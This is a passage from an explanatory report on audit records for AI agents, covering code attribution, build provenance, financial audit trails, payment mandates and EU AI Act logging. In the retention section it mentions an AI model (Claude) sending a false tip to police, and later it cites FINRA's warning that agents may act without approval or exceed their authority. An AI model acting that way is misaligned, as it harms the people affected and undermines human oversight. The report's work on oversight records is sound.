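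Because older records are less likely to be needed, a system can start with full detail and reduce it in stages. Errico and colleagues recommend a fast, searchable store for recent records, a cheaper archive for older ones, and summaries of each session or incident. With invented periods, the city's schedule for payments might be:

| Age | What the city keeps | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
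| Up to 6 months | Documents, model inputs and outputs, and every tool call | Nothing lost yet |
| 6 months to 2 years | Tool calls with their important arguments, approvals, hashes and links | Read the invoice from its own records, or rerun the model from a chosen point |
| Over 2 years | The payment, its approval, the sources of its account number and amount, and links to related runs | Find the step where an error began |

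The software should keep a summary of any run whose results are still in use, however old the run is. For example, if an agent saved a wrong account number in its memory in January and another run used it for a payment in September, deleting the January record would remove the evidence of where the number came from.

Each stage should last longer than the likely detection delay, with extra time for investigation. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip 81 days after Claude sent it. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 90 days, the police would have had nine days to ask for the evidence. Security attacks can take far longer to discover. Hossain and colleagues describe campaigns that last months or years, while Michael and colleagues report that organisations often delete system logs within days.

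When storage is tight, summarising logs can be better than deleting them. Space for 10 days of full logs would hold about 110 days of summaries at the 91% reduction that Michael and colleagues measured. An investigator who learned of an attack after two months could still look for its source, though many of the steps would be missing.

The city can estimate the likely delay from past incidents, but it shouldn't rely on its own logs alone. If it deletes records after 90 days, it will find almost no incidents with longer delays by searching the logs, so the deletion rule will seem to work well however many such incidents it has hidden. Complaints from residents, suppliers and banks are a better check because they can arrive after the records are gone.

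## How much detail does production code need?

Software teams start with a better record of their work than accountants or caseworkers, because Git, the most widely used version control system, keeps every committed version of every file. So the city only has to decide what to add to that history when an agent writes much of the code.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to stop people from guessing passwords on the payments software. The agent adds 26 lines to the file login.py, including this one:

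```
if session.failed_logins >= 10:
```

The developer changes the 10 to a 5, runs the tests and merges the change. But the line counts failed logins per session, meaning one continuous visit, so an attacker can make four guesses, start a new session and repeat this indefinitely. A month later, an attacker exploits this flaw.

### Five records of one change

| Record | Debugging | Security review | Licensing | Liability |
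|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note on the commit | Identifies the run and the model version | Helps find other changes by the same model | Discloses that AI was used | Identifies the approver |
| Diff | Shows the flaw | Shows what to review | Allows comparison with published code | Shows what the approver saw |
| Attribution of each line | Links a line to the run that wrote it | Finds lines by a faulty model that are still in use | Roughly separates AI lines from human ones | Adds little |
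| Conversation | Shows what the developer asked for | Shows warnings and any outside text the agent read | Gives evidence of human creative input | Shows what the developer knew |
| Tokens | Might show that the model wavered | Adds almost nothing | Adds almost nothing | Adds almost nothing |

An engineer can find the flaw by reading the diff, whoever wrote the line. The conversation might explain how the flaw got there. Perhaps the agent warned that counting per account would require a database change, and the developer told it to go ahead without one. The agent's explanation may not be its real reason for writing the line that way, but the city would know that the agent had warned the developer.

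A token-level record might show that the model gave "session" a 60% chance and "account" 40%, but that wouldn't help anyone repair the login or decide who was at fault. It would also be bulky. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) includes a sample note for a small change to the space below a page title, for which the model wrote about 3,000 tokens and read about 475,000, most of them cached.

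The same format would give the login change a compact note. The two bottom lines are additions for the city:

```
AI-Tool: OpenAI Codex
AI-Model: gpt-5.5 medium
AI-Task: Limit repeated failed logins
AI-Role: code-generation
Tests-Run: login tests, 48 passed
Approved-By: (name of the reviewer)
```

### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification for recording which lines came from AI and which conversation produced them. Cursor makes a popular AI code editor. Shortened, a record of the login change would look like this:

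```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "(unique identifier of this record)",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-03T09:12:00Z",
  "vcs": { "revision": "a1b2c3d4...", "type": "git" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/login.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "ranges": [{
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5c07d3e4",
        "start_line": 42,
        "end_line": 67
      }],
      "contributor": {
        "model_id": "openai/gpt-5.5",
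        "type": "ai"
      },
      "url": "(link to the stored conversation)"
    }]
  }]
}
```

The revision is the commit's identifier, and the line numbers apply only to that revision. To look up a line, the engineer runs Git's "blame" command to find which commit last changed it, opens the trace for that commit and file, and looks for a range that contains the line. The engineer has to use the line's number in that commit, which Git can also show. For example, if somebody has since added ten lines at the top of the file, today's line 61 is line 51 in the trace.

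The content hash helps find a block of code that has moved, but only if its text is unchanged. It does not protect against tampering, because MurmurHash was not designed to resist deliberate forgery. The hash in the sample has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a codebase with 100,000 different blocks would contain roughly one pair whose hashes matched by chance.

Most of the useful fields in Agent Trace are optional. A valid record can consist of a version, an identifier, a time, a file, a line range and the word "ai", with no model, conversation or revision. A tool can therefore comply but omit the revision that the city needs to interpret the line numbers. If the record includes a conversation link, it may lead to a vendor's server, and the evidence then lasts only as long as the vendor keeps it.

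The specification was still a request for comments at version 0.1.0 in late November 2026. Its schema accepts only two-part version numbers, such as 1.0, so its own sample record would fail validation. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules and several other supporters, and independent developers have built tools for it, including *agent-trace CLI*. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Agent Trace* (2026), rated the specification "Assess" in April and reported early interest from teams. This is evidence of support among toolmakers, which is much easier to get than regular use.

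### How Git AI collects attribution

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, collects this kind of information while the agent works. After each tool call that edits a file or runs a command, it compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It marks changes that the developer makes between the agent's runs as human. When the developer commits, it combines these checkpoints into a Git note, which is text that Git stores alongside a commit without changing the commit itself. For the login change, the note might contain:

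```
src/login.py
  session_1 42-50,52-67
```

Further down, the note lists the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the full session. Git AI stores the session outside the repository, which is sensible because secrets easily end up in transcripts.

These links are observed, so they deserve more trust than a developer's recollection, but they can still be wrong. If the developer copies code from a chatbot in a web browser, Git AI has no agent session to attach it to and would presumably count it as human-written. Someone with permission to rewrite the notes can also do so without altering the commit's identifier, so the city should restrict that permission.

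Git AI works with at least a dozen coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Aidan Cunniffe announced version 1.2 in *Git AI Everywhere*. The project's website now describes it as part of OpenAI, which is a possible conflict of interest when a team uses it to compare OpenAI's agent with a competitor's, although the code is open source and anyone can inspect it.

### What breaks line attribution

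The note above omits line 51 from the agent's session. The agent wrote the faulty condition, but the developer changed one number in it, so the whole line counts as human-written. Agent Trace has a "mixed" label for such cases, which is more accurate but still doesn't show who wrote which part.

Ordinary Git operations cause other errors:

| Operation | What goes wrong | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
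| Squashing (combining several commits into one) | One AI label covers everybody's lines | Merge the line records too |
| Rebasing (recreating commits on top of newer code) | The commits get new identifiers, so old records point to the wrong place | Copy the records to the new commits |
| Moving or copying code | The record still has the old file or position | Search for the content hash |
| Reformatting | Git blames the commit that changed the spacing | Tell Git to ignore that commit |

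Squashing does the most damage to labels on whole commits. *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code* (2026) describes a project that squashes each pull request, a proposed set of changes, into one commit. If an agent wrote 200 lines of a pull request and people wrote 800, the label would cover all 1,000. The author accepts this partly because it encourages developers to make smaller changes. Comments in the code were worse because they became outdated as people rewrote the lines beneath them.

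Agent Trace leaves it to each tool to handle rebases and merges. Git AI rewrites its notes after both, usually within 100 milliseconds. According to Git AI's description of version 1.0, the tool replays the new commits in order and matches lines to their original session, even if a developer adjusted them while resolving a conflict. After such a match, a link that was originally observed is partly inferred. Git AI still lists renaming a file with "git mv" as a gap, and an older version of its documentation also warned about copying, reformatting and undoing edits.

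Git AI calls its attribution accurate, but its explanation of the method gives no error rate. Agent Trace's sample record includes a "confidence" of 0.95, but only to illustrate an optional field. The city could measure accuracy by preparing commits in which it knows who wrote each line, then checking the attribution after squashes, rebases, file renames and reformatting. It should report errors for each operation separately, since one mishandled rename can mislabel an entire file.

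### The Linux kernel drops its AI label

The Linux kernel's developers tried a much coarser record. In Linux 7.0, the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because he thought model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. The documentation had adopted the shorter tag by August, but by 5 November its wording no longer included any "Assisted-by" tag.

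Senior Linux kernel developers had agreed to drop the tag for disclosing AI use at a meeting in Prague on 8 October. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), citing figures from the news site LWN, reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the Linux 7.3 cycle had the tag. Actual use was surely much higher, and one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used language models. If half of the changes had involved AI, so would 44% of the untagged ones, and a reviewer could have inferred very little from a missing tag.

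Some contributors didn't know about the rule, while others feared a backlash. A participant in the debate over Brauner's patch pointed out that maintainers couldn't enforce the rule because they had no definite proof when a contributor denied using AI. Jeff Layton of Red Hat, quoted in a reply by Laurent Pinchart, objected that nobody had made clear why the project wanted the information.

Pinchart wanted to keep a disclosure requirement. According to LinuxStans, he argued that, like the kernel's other rules, a policy sets expectations even if some people ignore it. That's a fair point, but an expectation is a much weaker basis for an audit than a reliable record.

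The Linux kernel project still requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent must not add "Signed-off-by", the line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. In separate documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, the project asks contributors to describe the tools, the prompts or a summary of them, the affected parts and the tests. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reported in October that this guidance would stay.

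Attendees at the Prague meeting suggested putting such details in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. Reviewers would see them when they need them, but an engineer who examined the commit years later would have to search the mailing list. The Kubernetes project, which makes software for running applications across many machines, similarly requires disclosure but forbids "assisted-by" lines for AI in commits, according to a message in the kernel debate.

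The kernel project relied on declarations from thousands of contributors whose computers it doesn't control. The city can install a recorder on its developers' machines, so poor compliance is a weaker argument against automatic attribution for the city. Layton's objection still applies, because the city should know how it would use the attribution records.

### When most code is AI-written

In October Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, published changes to how Linux reads files. LinuxStans reports that he used Claude Code for the code, test programs, review and first draft of the description. A line-level record would show mostly AI authorship, even though a highly experienced kernel developer directed the work. A beginner's handwritten patch could easily deserve more scrutiny than his changes.

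The label also becomes less informative as AI writes more of the code. If agents wrote 95% of the city's software, learning that a faulty line came from AI would rule out only 5% of the code. A record of the task, test results and approver would help an engineer much more. In the login example, the engineer could see that none of the 48 tests tried a second session, and add one that did.

Line attribution is more useful when it identifies the model or run. If the city learned that one model version often mishandled sessions, it could search for code written by that version that is still in use. Commit notes would work nearly as well if each commit contained the work of only one run. Developers would have to avoid squashing commits from different runs together, which is probably easier than maintaining a perfect record of every line.

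### Does licensing need line-level records?

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that dropping the kernel's tag could make the kernel's licence, the GPL, unenforceable. The GPL relies on copyright to require anyone who distributes a modified kernel to share the source code. The US Copyright Office lets people claim their own contributions to a work that includes AI-generated text, and expects them to disclose the AI-generated parts. LPAR argues that if nobody can tell the human contributions from the AI-generated parts, nobody can claim copyright.

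This goes too far for the kernel as a whole, since removing the tag doesn't affect the copyright in decades of human-written code. The argument is stronger for a new program that an agent wrote almost entirely. Even there, a line-level record wouldn't settle the copyright question, because a person may have contributed creatively by selecting and arranging AI-written parts. Agent Trace explicitly excludes legal ownership and copyright. A company that sells its source code may have reason to keep drafts and conversations that show what people contributed. The city has much less reason to keep them for this purpose.

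The city might also worry that the agent had reproduced someone else's licensed code. Agent Trace doesn't record which training data influenced a line, so an "ai" label wouldn't help. The city would do better to compare the code with published software, which it can do without a provenance record.

### What build provenance proves

None of these records shows that the program on the payments server came from the code that the reviewer approved. Build provenance fills that gap. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security framework that Google introduced in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains. Its provenance uses the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about the steps in making software. In simplified form, the city's statement would contain:

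```
product:    payments-2.4, with its SHA-256 hash
source:     payments repository, commit a1b2c3d4...
built by:   the city's build server
signature:  made with the build server's key
```

Before installing the program, the payments server checks the signature, hashes the file and confirms that the source is an approved commit. These checks would detect a file that an intruder replaced after the build, or one that an agent built from an unreviewed branch. They would not detect the login flaw, because the file would be a correct build of the flawed code.

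SLSA's build levels differ in how hard the provenance statement is to forge. Level 1 requires only that the statement exist, while level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps. This matters when an agent can edit build scripts, since a script with access to the key could sign a false statement.

SLSA also has a source track, whose highest level requires two people to review each change. The track covers how code entered the repository but doesn't establish whether a person or an AI wrote a particular line. The commit identifier connects all these records, so an engineer can trace the program on the server to its commit, then to the approver and tests, and finally to the conversation if the city has kept it.

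### Reverting the code and repairing the damage

The city can remove the faulty login check in minutes because Git already has the previous version, but reverting the code doesn't recover any data the attacker copied. To find out which accounts were exposed, the city needs to compare the login records with the times when the faulty version went live and was replaced. Those two times would narrow the search far more than the 26 line labels would.

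Database migrations, which change how a database is organised, can delete data that Git can't restore. Suppose the agent writes a migration that deletes the column holding suppliers' old account numbers. Git can restore the migration file, and a reverse migration can recreate the column, but the column will be empty. The city needs a backup from just before the migration. The city should also record the exact command, the database it ran on and the number of rows affected, because the same file could be harmless on a test database and destructive on the live one.

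### Levels by part of the codebase

The following levels are an inference from these costs and failures, not a tested standard. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Part of the codebase | What to record |
|---|---|
| Documentation and prototypes with no access to real data | The diff, task, model version, run identifier and person who merged the change |
| Ordinary features | The tests and their results, the reviewer, build provenance and deployment times |
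| Login, permissions, encryption and payments | The conversation and tool calls under restricted access, a second reviewer, and a separate commit for each run |
| Migrations, deletion scripts and server settings | The before-state, the exact command, its target and result, and the approval to run it |

Automatic line attribution would be optional at every level. It is easiest to justify under the decision rule when several agents and people edit the same sensitive files, which makes separate commits for each run impractical.

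One objection is that folders are a poor guide to risk. A small change to a shared library for handling dates could make every login session last a year, and an agent could put dangerous code in a folder where changes are recorded in little detail. The city should therefore classify a change by what it can affect when it runs, and use the stricter level when it can't tell. That requires judgement, and developers in a hurry may underestimate the risk.

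The city could avoid most of those decisions by recording every coding run in the same detail, since a long run may take up only 0.2 MB. It would then use the levels only to decide how long to keep conversations and how many people should review a change. This seems better than switching recorders on and off by folder, provided the city can keep passwords and residents' data out of the transcripts.

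Developers may also object that the records will be used to monitor them. Git AI promotes its software partly as a way to measure how much AI-written code survives review and stays in use. If managers used such figures to rank staff, developers would have a reason to paste in code by hand or make pointless edits to AI lines, which would make the attribution less accurate. The city could reduce that incentive by allowing access to the records only for investigations and keeping them out of performance reviews.

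## How much detail do financial actions need?

The city can decide how much to record about its code, but the law often sets the level of detail for banks, brokers and exchanges, in one case down to a ten-millionth of a second.

### Timestamps that follow the speed of trading

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) set how precisely trading firms and trading venues, such as stock exchanges, had to record the time of each order. A stricter regulation, 2025/1155, replaced it on 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) set out the new limits.

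| Activity | Largest clock error | Timestamp unit, old rule | Timestamp unit, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms: high-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 0.1 microseconds |
| Firms: voice trading | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| Firms: requests for quotes that need a human response or don't allow algorithmic trading | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| Firms: negotiated transactions | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
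| Firms: any other trading | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | No row in the table |
| Venues: systems that take more than 1 millisecond to respond | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| Venues: faster systems | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 0.1 microseconds |

These limits depend on the speed of trading, not on the money at stake or whether anyone can undo the trade. A €100 million bond sale agreed by telephone needs a timestamp to the nearest second, while an algorithm's €100 order needs a timestamp ten million times finer.

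Regulators need precise timestamps to put events in the right order. In front-running, for example, a trader who knows that a large order is coming buys first and profits when that order moves the price. If both orders have the same timestamp, a regulator can't tell which came first. A busy venue may receive several thousand orders a second, and timestamps in whole seconds would give them all the same time. At 5,000 orders a second, one arrives every 200 microseconds on average.

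People trading by telephone produce far fewer events per second. They also enter each trade in the system some time after agreeing it, so extra decimal places would add little information. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) gives these reasons and says the limits vary with the activity to avoid unnecessary costs.

A finer timestamp doesn't make a clock more accurate. Two high-frequency firms' clocks may each be off by 100 microseconds in opposite directions, so a regulator can't reliably order their trades if the timestamps are less than 200 microseconds apart. The move from 1-microsecond to 0.1-microsecond timestamps therefore helps mainly with events recorded by the same clock.

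The city's agent waits seconds for each model response, so timestamps in milliseconds are precise enough. Disagreement between clocks is a bigger risk. If the approval system's clock runs three seconds fast, an approval given two seconds before a payment will appear to come one second after it. The city can avoid this by including the signed approval in the request to the bank, since the approval must then have come first, whatever the clocks show.

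### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders in US shares and options. It records when someone places an order, where brokers send it, and whether they change, cancel or execute it. Exchanges and brokers each report their part, and the system links the parts into one history per order.

Regulators also use an older system, electronic blue sheets, which contains only completed trades. That isn't enough to investigate spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead other traders and cancels them before they go through. The evidence is mostly in the cancelled orders, much as the evidence against an agent may be in its blocked calls.

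The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, estimated in 2016 that CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the original 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator, which jointly own CAT, cut that budget to $228 million in May 2025 and $188 million in November. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

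Most of the overrun came from growth in the number of records. The estimate in the 2016 plan was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024. Options quotes grew especially fast, from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The cost of each record actually fell. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), cloud computing fees were $136 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2024, while the number of events rose by 41%:

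```
2022:  $136 million / 109 trillion events = $1.25 per million events
2024:  $135 million / 154 trillion events = $0.88 per million events
```

At the 2024 rate, recording the city's 200,000 daily tool calls for a year would cost about $64. This estimate excludes fixed costs, and a tool call usually takes up more space than a quote, but the city clearly doesn't face the SEC's problem.

### What did the cuts remove?

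The SEC has approved four main rounds of cuts since December 2024.

| Date | Main changes | Estimated yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Stop linking options market makers' quotes into order histories, and move older raw files to cheaper storage | $30 million in the first year |
| September 2025 | Allow deletion after five years instead of six, and of options quotes after one year | Not included in the other estimates |
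| January 2026 | Stop collecting customers' names, addresses and birth dates, and delete those already held | $7–9 million |
| March 2026 | Allow deletion after three years, and of options market makers' quotes after six months | $55–73 million for the whole package |

According to FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*, the March package also lets the exchanges stop reporting rejected messages and stop provisionally linking orders unless a regulator asks. A public comment to the SEC, *Consolidated Audit Trail Data Retention and Cost Optimization*, puts the projected saving from the storage changes at $23.5–32 million a year.

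Some of these cuts remove very little useful information. Regulators still receive final links a few days after each trade, so they rarely need provisional ones. Rejected messages are more useful to keep, because repeated failed attempts can show what a trader was trying to do.

Deletion after three years is the most serious loss, and it is hard to reconcile with the five years that the SEC generally has to seek a civil penalty. The SEC could discover a suspected spoofer in year four and find that CAT no longer had the cancelled orders, though the blue sheets might still show the completed trades. Longer storage would have cost more, however, and the SEC concluded that the package preserves CAT's core functions.

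Better Markets' *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) defends the database as a way to protect investors. The group, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, points to a $47 million front-running case that the SEC brought in 2022. SEC staff used CAT to find the suspicious trades and work out how the trader had profited. This is good evidence that linked order data can expose fraud, although one case doesn't show how many investigations would fail after the cuts. Corso's *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (2026) reports that the exchanges told the SEC in June that there was "no realistic fallback" for CAT.

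Privacy campaigners want the SEC to abolish the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Demands SEC Shutter Its Illegal Investor Data Dragnet* (2026) calls CAT an unconstitutional collection of every investor's trades and says regulators can access the data forever. The new deletion rules weaken the claim about permanent access, although they permit deletion without requiring it.

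Removing the names only partly addresses the privacy concern. Each customer still has a code in CAT that connects their trades across brokers, and a regulator can ask a broker who the customer is. Those requests carry their own risk. One commenter told the SEC that a single blue-sheet response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. Still, a regulator has to make a separate request to connect a name with a trading history, which is better than keeping both in one database. The city could identify residents by code in its agent logs and keep their names in the case system.

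The SEC's April 2026 concept release asked whether to abolish CAT and how much detail to collect about each kind of event. On 20 November, after a long dispute about cost, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the database and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as now, so CAT would largely keep its reduced level of detail. They would also have to keep their own records of this information for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

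### What must a broker record about an AI agent?

CAT records that a broker placed an order, but not what an AI agent read or was told beforehand. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that agents may act without human approval or exceed their authority, and that a long chain of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and consider how to follow an agent's actions and decisions. The report creates no new legal duties.

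The binding rules are older and don't mention agents. SEC Rule 17a-3 requires brokers to keep a memorandum of each customer order, including its terms, the account, and the times the broker received and entered it. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep these memoranda and communications about their business for three years. It also requires electronic storage that either prevents changes or keeps enough history to recreate the original record.

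Suppose a customer writes to a broker's AI agent, "Sell enough shares to raise $20,000 for tuition." The agent looks up her holdings, compares the tax on two of them and sells 150 shares of one company.

| Part of the run | Do the existing rules require a record? |
|---|---|
| The order to sell 150 shares | Yes, in the order memorandum |
| The customer's message and the agent's reply | Very probably, as business communications |
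| The instructions that the broker gave the model | Unclear |
| The tax comparison and the choice of shares | Unclear, unless another rule covers the advice |
| The model version | No explicit requirement |

If the customer later complains about her tax bill, the memorandum will show that the broker carried out the order correctly, but she and the broker would need the tax comparison to find out why the agent chose those shares. A broker that waits for the SEC or FINRA to settle the unclear rows may lose the evidence first. It would be safer to keep the order, the message, the figures the agent compared and the model version now, and restrict access to the full prompts.

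### A trading loss that nobody could explain

In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) show why recording versions is important. They studied QuantPits, their own live system for choosing Chinese shares. Language-model agents made most of the changes to its software, while a person set their tasks, supervised what went live and made the trades. Over the year to 30 September 2026, the account made money and beat a broad market index. It did poorly for part of the spring and then recovered strongly.

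A natural explanation is that market conditions became unfavorable to the system's strategy and later improved. To test that, Liu and Chen needed to know whether the same system had been running throughout. Their archive documented changes to the code and settings during the bad period, but it had no complete link from each recommendation to the code, settings, model files and data that had produced it.

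Liu and Chen give a precise test for when an archive settles a question. Take every history that fits the surviving records, and let C(h) be the answer to the question in history h:

```
the archive settles the question if
    C(h1) = C(h2)  for every pair of histories h1, h2 that fits the records
```

For example, in March 2026 a change to the software altered how it found the stored model used for a prediction. If a recommendation's record doesn't identify the run that produced it, either the old method or the new one may have been used, and nobody can tell from the records which to examine. Saving a run identifier that leads to the exact code, settings and data would show which method was used.

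Human steps between recommendation and trade were another complication. When the operator couldn't buy a recommended share, he or she could choose a substitute from a list about three times as long as the main selection. A poor return might therefore come from the model, the substitution or the way the operator divided the cash. The record has to keep the recommendation and the actual trade separate and link them.

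Proposed changes need the same treatment. In June, a language model reviewing the system proposed changing a date setting that had no effect in the mode then running. The operator noted that nobody applied the change. Without that note, an investigator could have mistaken the proposal for a change to the live system.

Complete links would still not have explained the loss. Judging whether another version would have done better requires assumptions about the trades that would have followed. Liu and Chen have proposed a way to record the links but haven't tested whether it improves diagnosis.

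Recording the missing links would have added very little data. The system made recommendations roughly once a week, so about 50 sets of identifiers would have covered the year, provided the operator also kept the versions they pointed to. The city should likewise save the versions of the agent's code, instructions and settings with every payment run, alongside the model version.

### Signed payment mandates

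When an agent spends money, the record also has to show that someone authorised the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which it announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies, does this with signed statements called mandates. The first version had three:

| Mandate | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent | What the user wants the agent to buy, under which conditions and until when |
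| Cart | The exact items, price and seller |
| Payment | The payment itself, that an agent took part, and whether the user was present |

The seller commits to the price by signing the cart. If the user is present, she signs that exact cart to approve it. If she is away, she signs the intent mandate in advance, and the agent buys within the mandate's limits. Each signature covers hashes of the content, so a price changed later would no longer match the signature.

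The protocol is mainly for shopping, but the city could link its supplier payment in the same way. With invented identifiers, the record would be:

```
instruction:    INS-118, signed by the finance officer
                paving invoices up to €50,000 each, until 31 March
invoice:        PAV-2207, €48,200, with its hash
purchase order: PUR-0931, €48,200
account:        (number), from supplier register entry 614, version 3
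payment order:  PAY-5520, €48,200, for INS-118 and PAV-2207
approval:       officer's signature over the hash of PAY-5520
agent:          run identifier, code version, model version
bank:           confirmation of PAY-5520, €48,200, same account
```

An auditor checks authority by verifying both of the officer's signatures and confirming that the payment fell within the instruction's limit and dates. The auditor checks the amount by comparing the purchase order, invoice, payment order and bank confirmation. The payment order's identifier also shows whether the agent sent the same payment twice. The auditor doesn't need the agent's reasoning or the rest of the mailbox for any of these checks.

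The officer's signature on the payment order covers the account number, which her general instruction did not, though she may not have looked closely at the number. If the city let the agent pay smaller invoices under the general instruction alone, the number's source in the supplier register would matter more.

Signatures also don't prevent a false invoice from passing through every step above if a fraudster has already changed the supplier register. The protocol therefore has the seller sign too. If the contractor signed its invoices, including the account number, with a key that the city had verified in advance, a forger would need that key as well.

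### Card, instant and blockchain payments

The method of payment affects which of these details can still help recover money. If the agent buys €300 of software by card and the seller never delivers, the city can dispute the charge, often for up to 120 days under the main card networks' rules. The signed cart would show what the seller had promised. The same record could also help the seller defeat an unjustified dispute.

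An instant euro transfer reaches the recipient within ten seconds, and the payer usually needs the recipient's cooperation to get the money back. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the recipient's name matches the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. The city's software should stop when it receives a warning and record the result of the check, along with the name of anyone who overrides the warning. Organisations can opt out of this check for batch payments, but that would be a mistake for payments that an agent prepares.

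No bank or card company can reverse a confirmed blockchain transfer. The issuers of some digital currencies can freeze stolen funds, but the city couldn't count on that. A detailed record might at least help the police trace the money, since the transfers are often public.

For a card payment, the city should keep the order, the seller's promise and proof of delivery until the dispute period ends. With an instant or blockchain transfer, it has to rely mostly on its checks before the money leaves.

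## How much detail do governance decisions need?

An accountant can check a supplier payment against an amount, an account number and an approval. A city's decision to refuse someone housing benefit depends on reasons, so the most useful unit to record is a single reason. Each reason consists of a fact about the resident, the evidence for that fact, the rule that makes it relevant and the conclusion. The resident can challenge each part separately, for example if the agent misread her bank statement, applied last year's savings limit or counted money that the rule excludes.

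A log of tool calls would show that the agent opened the statement and the housing rules, but she would have to guess how the agent combined them. A token-level record would be much longer and leave her with the same problem.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed back welfare payments using figures that many recipients could not trace. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half:

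```
actual income:    13 fortnights in work     × A$2,000 = A$26,000
                  13 fortnights on benefits × A$0     = A$0

averaged income:  A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight
```

This person reported everything correctly, but the averaged figures suggest A$1,000 of hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

The demand for repayment should have labelled the A$1,000 as an inferred figure. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's letters as unclear. A line reading "annual income divided by 26" would have shown many people what had gone wrong. To dispute a debt, they often had to find payslips or bank statements that were several years old. The missing evidence was mostly ordinary payroll records, which a better software log would not have replaced.

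Recording the method behind each debt would also have helped with refunds. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one averaged debt was invalid, which cast doubt on every other debt calculated the same way. With the method on file, officials could have found those debts without waiting for each person to complain.

Even a perfect record of each debt would not have prevented the main harm, because the averaging itself had no proper legal basis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it might not comply with the law. The scheme went ahead with that warning on file. Refunds could return people's money but not undo their distress. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the wrongly claimed debts at about A$1.76 billion, from about 433,000 people.

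### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists access to essential services among the fields covered, and the Act includes public benefits in that field. A system can fall outside the category if it doesn't materially influence decisions, but the city could hardly claim that about an agent that recommends refusals.

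Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that Article 12 requires such systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

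Article 12 generally prescribes no format or fields, so a log could serve all three purposes without containing the reasons for any individual decision. Article 12 also doesn't mention protection against tampering. The Help Net Security article, whose author is building a tool that signs agent logs, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it undetected. That claim is too strong, because a resident could still compare the city's log with her own letters.

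The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the log must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator can use these fields to reconstruct much of how one person came under suspicion. The required fields do not include the strength of the match, which the person's lawyer would surely ask about.

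The city will need to keep more detailed records than Article 12 requires because Article 86 of the same Act gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk AI decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The city would struggle to provide that explanation if it kept only timestamps and error codes.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates:

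| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

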